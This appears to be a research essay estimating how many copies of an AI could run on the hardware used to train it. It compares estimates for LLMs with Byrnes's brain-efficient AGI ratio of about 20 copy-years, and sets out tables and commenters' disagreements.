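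Measured speeds can exceed the formula's prediction because the formula starts from the speed the cluster reached in training, which for Arcee was about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. Epoch AI assumes that the operator stores Kimi's weights in four bits each, and the newest of these chips have a peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in four-bit arithmetic. Even a chip that leaves most of that speed unused can do more arithmetic per second than it did in training.

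The formula greatly overestimates the number of copies when texts are long. Requests from AI systems that write software average around 25,000 tokens of input, and a long session can reach several hundred thousand. An AI doing a full job would often have that much material to keep track of. But Epoch AI assumes that each request is processed from scratch, so in the longest case the chips process 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they generate. A copy that stayed on one task could reuse most of that processing, so the estimate of 30,000 copies is probably too low.

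For Beam, which Reflection measured directly, the real count was between a fifth and a thirteenth of the formula's result. The Kimi figures for medium-length texts also give a fifth. Dividing the formula's result by five or ten therefore seems a reasonable first correction for today's LLMs, but it could easily be wrong for an AI with a different design.

### How many AI workers could a company run?

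Denain and colleagues mainly asked how many workers OpenAI could replace on tasks its models can already do. They estimated that in 2025 the company had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, a little under half of its total. These chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations per day, and GPT-5 probably needs between 1 × 10¹¹ and 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so they could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. As a check, they estimated from ChatGPT's traffic that GPT-5 was generating about 20 trillion tokens per day, and settled on a middle value of 19 trillion.

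Dividing 19 trillion tokens by a day's human thinking, assumed to be 240,000 tokens, gives 80 million workers. Dividing by GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks instead gives 2.4 million to 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers work eight hours a day, so if each copy ran all day and did the work of three people, 7 million workers would be about 2.3 million copies.

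Epoch AI compares this with the brain method, which would give only about 100,000. It describes that as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times as large. The abstract gives "tens of millions" of workers, which would fit the factor of 500 better, so the two numbers may come from different versions of the calculation.

Their guess that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token is also evidence about how models grow. Davidson's extrapolation implied about 5 trillion, and his figure for GPT-4 was already 500 billion. If they are right, OpenAI kept the cost of running its models roughly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as Aschenbrenner expected. But one generation doesn't establish a trend, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has a strong reason to keep its main product cheap to run. A company trying to build the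 first general AI might accept a much higher cost.

Other methods give numbers of the same order. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that, on tasks models can already solve, half an hour on an H100 does as much as an hour of expert human labour. By that measure, OpenAI's 480,000 chips would support 960,000 copies at once, or 2.9 million eight-hour workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives only 6.8 million "digital employees" for the whole world, assuming that each generates 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens per second. One of its methods starts from the roughly $90 billion that customers pay AI companies each year. That method measures how much AI work people buy, which may be much less than the chips could do.

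These numbers go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate and its models still needed as many tokens for the same work, the 7 million workers of October 2025 would have grown to about 32 million a year later.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about how AI might develop, gives the highest recent figure. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superhuman AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. It puts human thinking at ten words per second, about the same as Davidson's figure. The same computing power could run 50 million copies at human speed, and all of the company's chips could run more than 800 million. The forecast assumes that by then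 AIs will have done much of the research needed to let them run on less computing power, so its estimate is for a company that built its first general AI some time earlier.

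## The calculation for an AI that learns as cheaply as a human brain

The estimates so far are for LLMs, which are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The same formula gives a much smaller count for an AI that learns from as little experience as a person does.

### Twenty copy-years

Byrnes estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a person's brain does about 20 times as much computation while growing up as in one year of adult work. Training is brain-efficient if it uses about as much compute as running the finished AI for the years a human takes to grow up. An AI trained this way would have a training-to-running ratio of about 20 copy-years. The estimate assumes that a child's brain does as much computation per second as an adult's, which is accurate enough for a rough figure.

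Karnofsky's assumptions in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* give 317 million copy-years, about 16 million times the 20 copy-years for an AI that learns with as little compute as a human brain. Byrnes puts the gap at about seven orders of magnitude and says he has no great explanation for it. The gap comes entirely from training compute, because both writers assume that a copy needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. Karnofsky's AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train, while twenty years of learning at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s takes only 6.3 × 10²² FLOP.

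Existing LLMs are much closer to the brain's ratio than Karnofsky's hypothetical AI is. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens are equivalent to about 226,000 copy-years at ten tokens per second per copy. That is 11,000 times the brain's ratio, a gap of four orders of magnitude. If a copy needs 100 tokens per second to keep up with a human worker, the gap is three orders of magnitude. The rest of Byrnes's seven orders of magnitude depends on Karnofsky's forecast that the first human-level AI will take vastly more training than today's models.

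### The brain's speed cancels out

Nobody knows how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain, and published estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Carlsmith estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Byrnes prefers the lower end of both ranges, and argues that code written to do the brain's job directly would need far less computation than a simulation of neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take much longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He therefore considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit.

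Others think that estimate is much too low. One commenter on Byrnes's 2023 essay put the requirement at about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on today's chips. These chips are fastest when every input connects to every output, but most neurons connect to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a chip would mostly be multiplying by zero. When Byrnes wrote the essay, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI at human parity would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration.

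The choice between these figures has no effect on the ratio. If running the AI takes R operations per second, twenty years of learning costs R × 20 years and one year of work costs R × 1 year:

Training-to-running ratio = (R × 20 years) / (R × 1 year) = 20

But R does determine how much hardware the builder needs. The next table shows this for a 100-day training run on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The table assumes that each chip reaches about half of that, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

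| Source of the estimate | Running compute per copy (R) | H100s needed to train in 100 days | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 7 | 73 |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 73 | 73 |
| Commenter | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 7,300 | 73 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 22,000 | 73 |

If the Metaculus forecasters were right, only a company with a large data centre could train a brain-like AGI in 100 days, and it could still run only 73 copies on the chips it used for training. Byrnes claims both that the AI would need little experience and that each second of experience would need little computation, but only the first claim affects the number of copies that the minimum hardware could run.

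### How training time changes the count

The number of copies that can run at once is the ratio divided by the training time in years:

N = 20 years / T

| Training time (T) | Copies at once (N) | H100s needed, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 | a tenth of one chip |
| 4 years | 5 | half of one chip |
| 1 year | 20 | 2 |
| 100 days | 73 | 7 |
| 30 days | 240 | 24 |
| 2 weeks | 520 | 52 |
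| 1 day | 7,300 | 730 |

A developer would end up with only a handful of copies if training were very slow, and not otherwise. A four-year run would give five, but developers have good reasons not to wait that long. A run of 14 or 15 months, the limit Finnveden cites for LLM training, would give 16 or 17. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes asks why anyone would train for a year when they could spend a few months speeding up the algorithm and then finish much sooner.

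Whatever the training time T, the copies would together do 20 years of work in that time. A builder who trained for a year would get 20 years of work over the following year, while one who trained for two weeks would get 20 years of work every two weeks.

Twenty years is a round number. Byrnes's earlier essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), starts from Cotra's figure of 30 years but suggests that an AI would need less, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults. With 15 to 30 years of experience, a 100-day run would give between 55 and 110 copies. Uncertainty about how long training takes affects the number of copies much more.

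### One gaming chip and a couple of weeks

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also expects training to take "maybe a couple weeks", which is hard to reconcile with his guess that one gaming chip would be enough.

Byrnes has in mind Nvidia's RTX 4090, which he credits with 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If a copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the chip runs it at slightly less than human speed, and twenty years of experience would take 24 years. Finishing in two weeks would require about 630 of these chips. One chip could finish in two weeks only if the AI needed about twelve days of experience instead of twenty years.

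Byrnes explains in a footnote that the two claims describe different training runs. A researcher with only one gaming chip might need "many months". Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten H100s or something similar, which would still be cheap. He also assumes that the AI would learn more than 100 times as fast as a person, because it would run faster, it could learn from several experiences in parallel, and humans spend much of their childhood on things that an AI developer doesn't need.

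Ten H100s at half their peak speed could run 100 copies that each need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Together, the copies could get through 20 years of experience in 73 days. Finishing in two weeks would require about five times that speed. This gap is not large, given that Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is too high and that much of childhood is unnecessary.

The number of copies depends on where the extra factor of five comes from. If each copy needs only a fifth as much computation, the ten chips can run about 520 copies, the number given in the table for a two-week run. If the AI instead learns what it needs from about four years of experience, each copy needs as much computation as before, and the same chips can run only 100.

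Another check uses Byrnes's claim that training would take 1,000 times less compute than LLM training did in 2022. He is referring to GPT-4, for which he uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his AI would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s at half speed would do this in 23 days, close to his estimate of a couple of weeks. One RTX 4090 would take more than seven years at the speed he gives for it. But that speed is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the commenter who proposed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s says the chip can reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on large matrix multiplications. At that speed, the run would take nearly eight months, which fits "many months".

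Byrnes's figures are therefore fairly consistent if the algorithm suits the fastest arithmetic on these chips. The commenter mainly objected that a brain-like algorithm would be poorly suited to that arithmetic. Even in Byrnes's preferred case, a small group with ten H100s would have between 100 and 500 copies, enough to staff a medium-sized company.

### Can many copies share one childhood?

A hundred chips can train an AI faster than one chip only if the learning can be split among them. This is routine for LLMs. The training program gives different chips different pieces of text, works out how each piece should change the weights, and combines the changes. But an AI that learned as a person does might have to learn from its experiences in order, with each lesson building on the one before.

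If the experience cannot be divided among several learners, the only way to shorten training is to run a single learner faster. A learner that runs at ten times human speed finishes 20 years of experience in two years, and its hardware can then run ten copies at human speed. At 100 times human speed, it finishes in 73 days, and the hardware can then run 100 copies. The number of copies equals the learner's speed-up, so any limit on how fast one learner can run also limits how many copies the minimum hardware can run.

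The speed at which a single learner could run is uncertain. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes starts from AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II. It trained for 14 days and used about 10²³ FLOP. Ten times as much computation at the same rate would take 140 days. By Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, that would be enough for 30 years of experience, so the learner would run at about 80 times human speed. This assumes that a brain-like algorithm can be divided among chips as well as AlphaStar was.

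Slow links between chips might be a limit, because neurons communicate constantly. Byrnes cites a 2015 comparison by the research group AI Impacts, which measured computers by how quickly they pass messages around a network. By that measure, the supercomputers of the time fell short of simulating a brain even at normal speed, by less than a factor of ten.

Byrnes thinks the comparison is too pessimistic, since most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain tissue 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay inside one chip. He estimates that traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the AI Impacts figure for the whole brain. He also points out that silicon chips are about ten million times faster than neurons, so programmers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work and still run the simulation at 100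 times the brain's speed. He says he isn't an expert on parallel computing, and both arguments are very rough.

Faster chips can't speed up some kinds of experience. If the AI needed 20,000 hours of practice with a real robot, and only one copy could practise at a time, training would take more than two years. The minimum hardware would then run fewer than ten copies, so "a handful" would be right in this case. Byrnes considers this scenario highly unlikely. He expects developers to use videos, books and virtual environments, which a fast learner can take in quickly, and to add a little real-world practice at the end.

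### Ten learners for an hour

A commenter on the 2021 essay argued that the speed of a single learner hardly matters, because developers would run many learners at once. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, mastered its games within hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at the same time, each at a fairly ordinary pace.

In a thought experiment, Byrnes imagines ten copies of an AI with a mind like an eight-year-old's. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. He asks whether the developers could then combine what all ten learned into one AI that is as good as if it had done the ten things one after another.

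Byrnes thought a machine-learning engineer would say yes, because the field has always done this, while a biologist would say no, because brains never evolved to do it. His own view was in between. Lessons about trucks and baking probably combine well, but a student has to learn multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation before more advanced mathematics. In the essay itself, he had assumed the biologist's answer as the worst case.

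The commenter replied that the biologist's argument proves nothing. Animals can't copy themselves and merge again, so evolution could never have used merging even if their learning methods allowed it. This seems right, but it only removes an argument against merging. Another commenter pointed out that nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, or how it learns so quickly from one experience at a time. LLM training averages over millions of tokens before each change to the weights, and a rule that works well without averaging might gain little from adding it.

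In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributes the difference to hardware. Thousands of identical digital models can study different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Knowledge in a brain depends on that particular brain, so a person can pass it on only by teaching, which is slow. A brain-like AGI on ordinary chips would be digital, so its copies could start out identical, as averaging requires. But the models Hinton describes learn by backpropagation, the method LLM developers use to calculate corrections to the weights. A different learning method might not allow the same kind of averaging.

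Byrnes and the commenter agreed that parallel learning would be useful, and disagreed mainly about how much of the learning could happen in parallel. Byrnes wondered whether parallel learning could cut the experience that must happen in sequence from 30 years to 15, 5 or even 2. The table shows what each of these figures would mean for a learner that runs at ten times human speed. Every row assumes 30 years of total experience, shared among several learners where possible.

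| Experience that must happen in sequence | Training time | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years (no merging) | 3 years | 10 |
| 15 years | 18 months | 20 |
| 5 years | 6 months | 60 |
| 2 years | 10 weeks | 150 |

Better merging lets the builder use more chips during training, and those chips can run more copies afterwards. In the last row, the hardware runs the equivalent of 150 human-speed learners during training and 150 finished copies once training ends.

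Merging would probably waste some experience, since learners that study at the same time repeat each other's work. If the learners needed 40 years of experience between them instead of 20, a 100-day run would take twice as much hardware, which could then run 146 copies instead of 73. Something similar happens in ordinary neural networks. The first commenter cites a 2021 result by Geiping and colleagues, who trained an image-recognition network in 3,000 steps instead of 117,000 but used more computation in total, because each step used the whole dataset.

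By 2025, Byrnes was assuming at least some of this. His hundredfold speed-up relies partly on parallel experience, and *Foom & Doom 1* lists merging what separate copies have learned among the advantages an AI would have over a person.

### The hardware a builder needs and the hardware it has

All of these small counts apply only if the builder has no more hardware than the training run needs. That might be true of a researcher working at home, but it wouldn't be true of a large AI company.

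Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s discovers the same method. At half their peak speed, its chips perform 10²⁰ operations per second in total. If each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the company can run:

N = 10²⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 1 million copies

A two-week training run would need only about 52 of those chips. After training, the company could copy the weights to all the others and run a million copies as soon as they loaded. It would have about 2,000 times as many copies as a builder with only the 52 chips, even though the AI and its training were the same.

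The formula N = C / (T × R) gives the wrong answer here because it assumes that training uses all of the hardware. For the formula to give a million copies, T would have to be about ten minutes, with a million learners each contributing ten minutes of a twenty-year childhood. No plausible method of merging the learners would make that work. If a builder has far more hardware than it can use for training, the number of copies it can run is the total speed of its chips divided by R.

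The number of copies now depends on the brain's speed, which is disputed and had cancelled out of the ratio. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the company could run 100,000 copies. With the commenter's 10¹⁷ it could run 1,000, and with the Metaculus median about 330. Memory limits could lower all of these numbers.

A stock of 100,000 chips is no longer large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the end of 2025 were 1.58 million and 1.19 million. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI covers, had the equivalent of 615,000. A single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had about 470,000. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 17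 million copies of a brain-like AGI.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of these chips, but the number of copies depends on how many chips a company can use on the day training ends, and most would already be in use. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers, so it could have run about 9 million copies without reducing service to customers. It would have had to stop its other research, but a company that had just trained the first general AI might be willing to do that.

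Even a small developer would probably have more chips than the minimum needed for one training run. Byrnes expects developers to need only one or two full training runs, along with many smaller experiments, some of them at the same time. The extra chips used for experiments could later run copies. A developer that did five full training runs at once would have enough chips to run five times as many copies as the table of training times gives.

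### Who would get there first?

The starting number of copies therefore depends heavily on who first makes the method work. Byrnes thinks a start-up or a university group could easily be first. People try out far more ideas on small clusters than on giant ones, and a group that found a much more efficient algorithm might develop it to human level on the machines it already had. If so, the first brain-like AGI might start with a few hundred copies or fewer.

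A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming chip, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. The first working version of a new method is usually inefficient, but someone with enough hardware can make it work anyway. The early system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts.

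That inefficiency could greatly raise the number of copies or leave it unchanged. If the early system needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but each copy still runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the ratio rises from 20 copy-years to 20,000. A 100-day training run would then take about 7,300 H100s, which could run 73,000 copies. If the system instead learns from a normal amount of experience but needs 1,000 times as much computation per second of it, each finished copy also needs 1,000 times as much computation to run. Training would take the same 7,300 chips, but they could run only 73 copies.

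The first reason Byrnes gives for why he might be wrong is similar to the second case. Researchers might miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with sheer computing power. Running the AI could then take at least 1,000 times as much computation as he expects.

A company with a huge cluster might also prefer fewer, larger AIs. Byrnes discusses the objection that if one gaming computer is enough for human-level intelligence, a giant cluster should be enough for something far more intelligent. If the company with 100,000 H100s built an AI that needed 1,000 times as much computation to run as a human-level one, it could run only 1,000 copies.

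If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI, though, small builders could matter as much as large ones. For example, 10,000 groups with ten H100s each would own 100,000 chips in total and could run a million copies, as many as the company.

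## Why the brain's ratio is so low, and whether an AI could match it

Developers can count on training an AI as efficiently as a brain only if whatever makes the brain's ratio low would also work on chips. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, thinks the ratio is low mainly because animals die. Others think evolution did most of the brain's training. Byrnes thinks the brain learns differently from an LLM. Each explanation implies a different number of copies.

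### Do brains stop training too early?

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman argued that brains get far too little training data for their size by the standards of AI training. If each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses counts as one parameter, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter would require 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A brain taking in ten tokens per second would need 6.3 million years to get through them.

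No animal lives that long, and a longer childhood is very risky. If a young small mammal has a 50% chance of dying every three months, half survive a three-month childhood, but only about one in a thousand would survive one of 30 months. A developer doesn't have this problem, because ten times as much training costs only about ten times as much.

An LLM of the brain's size, trained for the full 6.3 million years, would have a ratio of about 19 million copy-years, because training on a token takes three times as much compute as processing one in use. That is about a million times the brain's ratio, so early death could explain about six of the seven orders of magnitude between the brain and Karnofsky's AI.

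It would also mean that a developer shouldn't copy the brain's ratio. Training a network with 10¹⁴ parameters on 20 years of experience, or 6.3 billion tokens, would take about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would produce a better network if it trained 180 billion parameters on 3.6 trillion tokens. The smaller network would also need less compute to run, so the same hardware could run about 560 times as many copies.

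But companies have already trained LLMs with more compute than that, and none of them is a general AI. If the brain learned the way an LLM does, such short training should leave it much less capable than those models. Undertraining can explain the low ratio, but not why people learn so much from so little training. Shulman accepts this and says that brains learn more efficiently than current models.

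In a note added to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says he thinks there is some truth in the argument but doubts that it is most of the explanation, partly because the brain may hold much less information than its number of synapses suggests. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 100 billion bits. In 2024 he raised the limit to about a trillion, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The table shows how much training time the Chinchilla rule would require if each stored bit counted as one parameter.

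| What counts as a parameter | Number of parameters | Training time at ten tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Each synapse | 10¹⁴ | 6.3 million years |
| Each stored bit, Byrnes's 2024 limit | 10¹² | 63,000 years |
| Each stored bit, his original limit | 10¹¹ | 6,300 years |

Even the shortest of these periods is more than 300 times as long as a human takes to grow up. The 2024 corrections weaken his objection in another way. Byrnes now thinks a learning system needs far more capacity than it ends up using, because it has to keep track of many possible explanations that turn out to be wrong. The Chinchilla rule counts all of a network's parameters, including those that store nothing useful.

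He also points out that people's skills tend to level off, which would be surprising if their brains had received only a tiny fraction of the training they could use, but ageing makes this evidence hard to interpret. His best reason is that the Chinchilla rule comes from experiments on LLMs, and the cortex probably learns too differently for the rule to apply even roughly.

### Did evolution do most of the training?

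A newborn brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If evolution counts as training, the brain's true ratio is enormous. Cotra's report estimates that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history did about 10⁴¹ FLOP of computation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, that would be about 3 × 10¹⁸ copy-years. Repeating that computation on all the AI chips that existed in 2023 would take about 800 billion years.

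Almost nobody thinks a developer would have to do this. Evolution passes on a genome, and the human genome has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses. Byrnes compares the genome to the code of a machine-learning program, which sets up the network and the learning method, while the weights are learned afterwards. On this view, evolution corresponds to writing the code, and childhood corresponds to the training run.

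Evolution also used its computation very inefficiently. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that the best way we know to use a fixed amount of compute is to train one big model rather than divide it among millions of training runs for tiny ones. Animals lose most of what they learned when they die, and their offspring have to learn it again.

The comparison with code doesn't rule out innate knowledge, though, because even a small part of 750 megabytes could hold many useful starting assumptions about objects, faces or other people. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned the brain's design and learning settings, but thinks a small team could find adequate settings by trial and error. If he is wrong, a developer might have to teach its AI what a baby already knows. If that took as much experience as 1,000 childhoods, the ratio would rise from 20 copy-years to about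 20,000.

### Does the brain learn in a different way?

Different learning methods can need different amounts of data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the LSTM, an older type of language model, improved with scale along a different curve from the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to differ from both much more than they differ from each other.

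Nobody can test this directly without knowing the brain's algorithm. One possibility, which Byrnes quotes from another researcher, is that the brain uses far more synapses than it needs to store what it knows, because a very large network learns more from each experience. The brain would then need less data but use more computation for every second of life. That would lower the ratio in two ways, since training on less experience takes less computation and running a bigger network takes more.

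A developer might be able to undo the second effect. Byrnes compares the brain's spare capacity to the unused part of a large neural network, which developers can often remove by training a smaller network to imitate the large one. If that also worked for a brain-like AGI, each copy would need less compute than the original did while learning, so the training hardware could run more copies.

### The lifetime anchor

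Cotra considered brain-efficient training in her biological anchors report, under the name "lifetime anchor". She took Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

In 2019, that much computation cost about $10 million. She multiplied the amount of computation by a factor centred on 1,000 because she assumed an AI would learn less efficiently than a person, which gives about 10²⁷ FLOP. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

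*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* describes two main reasons for the low weight. First, the anchor doesn't fit what researchers know about neural networks. It would require a smaller model than Cotra thought likely, and the model would have to learn from tasks that give feedback within a few seconds, but learning important abilities may require much longer tasks. Second, if training were so cheap, a rich company could already have done it, and none had.

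Byrnes answers that we can infer little about a different algorithm from how current networks scale, and that no company could use an algorithm nobody had discovered. These replies are fair, but they depend on his starting assumption that such an algorithm exists and that people will discover it before LLMs become general AI. He says in the essay that he doesn't fully believe his assumptions. Cotra largely rejected them, so the 5% mostly reflects a disagreement about future discoveries, which we can't settle with arithmetic.

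They also disagree about the factor of 1,000. One of Cotra's arguments is that human technology usually uses 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as its natural counterpart, and takes even more to manufacture. Byrnes thinks this counts the same inefficiency twice. By his estimate, a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use about 200 kilowatts, which is already 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Another factor of 1,000 would bring it to 200 megawatts.

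He guesses that the factor should be well below one, because he expects direct code to need far less computation than a simulation of neurons.

The factor changes the number of copies only if it reflects a need for more experience. Cotra gives this as one of her reasons, because many models already need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. If an AI needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, her 30 years would become a ratio of about 30,000 copy-years.

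### How much data do language models need?

Children hear roughly two to seven million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13. A hundred million words is about 133 million tokens. Beam trained on 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, about 100,000 times as many.

The comparison is a little unfair to LLMs, because Beam learned about far more subjects than any child does, and children also learn from what they see and touch. The comparison also doesn't directly give the number of copies. If an LLM could become a general AI by reading 133 million tokens once over 100 days, its training hardware could run fewer than five copies. The brain's 20 copy-years, spread over the same 100 days, would give 73 copies, because a brain keeps computing when nobody is talking.

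Researchers have tried training language models on about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words. On some of its language tests, the best early entries beat models trained on trillions of words. But they learned only a narrow set of skills, and the winning team's model was trained on the same text hundreds of times. Training on the 133 million tokens 400 times would mean processing 53 billion tokens, and a 100-day run would leave enough hardware for about 1,800 copies, instead of five with a single pass. An AI can therefore learn from as much data as a child does and still need much more compute than a human brain uses during childhood.

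Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. They used larger networks, read the text repeatedly, adjusted training to prevent memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several networks. They estimated that this could match the results of their standard method trained on about five times as much data. They could then train a single, much smaller network to imitate the group and keep most of the benefit of averaging. This approach saves data, but it uses more compute for training and produces a model that takes little compute to run, so it would increase the number of copies. A fivefold saving in data is also tiny compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

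In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that its models were improving faster. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one at the new rate.

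This is rapid progress, but it doesn't show that the models need less data. Loss can fall because a developer uses more text, a bigger network, more compute or a better method. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Even that greater efficiency might not change the ratio if running the models also took less compute.

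LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained larger models. If so, the models may have used more data than before. Measuring their data efficiency would require OpenAI to publish how many tokens each model needed to reach a given loss.

Loss also covers only part of what a general AI has to learn. Kaplan (2026) includes a similar curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and notes that the curve doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A model could need less text in pre-training and still need a huge number of attempts at problems in that later stage.

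### Would brain-efficient training arrive suddenly?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that once a brain-like algorithm does anything that looks impressive, reaching superhuman AI will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* forecasts that a similar step will take millions of person-years. If Byrnes is right, the first general AI of this kind could match the brain's efficiency almost from the start.

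The commenter who expects the first working system to need a much larger cluster thinks the argument leaves out an intermediate stage, in which developers combine a crude version of the algorithm with LLMs to get useful results sooner. A simple idea can also take years to perfect. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but developing such models took many years of research.

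Both sides use game-playing programs as evidence. Byrnes says AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach skilled human level, and very little more to go far beyond it. The commenter replies that Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and estimates that going from a skilled player to one far above the world champion takes about 30 to 300 times as much compute. If a brain-like AGI needed 30 to 300 times as much experience to become superhuman, its ratio would be 600 to 6,000 copy-years.

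Developers might also have good reasons to train far beyond the minimum. The commenter suggests that the human brain's algorithm, with some changes, would do better after 10²⁶ FLOP of imitating the best human data. If running a copy took 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that much compute could run one copy for about 32,000 years. Hardware that completed the training in 100 days could therefore run about 116,000 copies at once, instead of 73.

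Byrnes doubts that imitation would help, because people ask about claims that make no sense to them, and a brain that automatically repeated what it heard would probably learn less. He agrees that predicting what other people will say is useful. The commenter thinks the difference between imitation and prediction hardly matters, because human data could help an early version of the system either way.

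Another commenter argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were useful on their own. Researchers who found only some of them would get a weaker or more expensive AI. But people who copy a finished machine don't have to find its parts in the order they evolved, and the copy, like that of a modern steam engine, might not run at all until the last part is in place.

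Byrnes asks what could hold researchers back for long once they broadly understood the brain, since they would have 100,000 neuroscience papers to help with the details. The commenter answers that the need for efficiency could, because cutting a system's computation from 1,000 times a human lifetime's to no more than a human's would take a series of improvements, each of which takes time to find.

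The history of LLMs supports the commenter's view, since their developers have found many improvements one after another. Byrnes would say that LLMs are the wrong guide. In another comment, the commenter estimated only about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to a vastly superhuman one within two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI.

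### What language models had done by late 2026

Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI rests partly on a forecast that LLMs would stall. In 2025, he argued that learning by imitation naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. He expected them to remain research tools, like search engines or code editors, and never to work as independent researchers.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76 has started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Existing human knowledge therefore did not limit what the model could do in that field.

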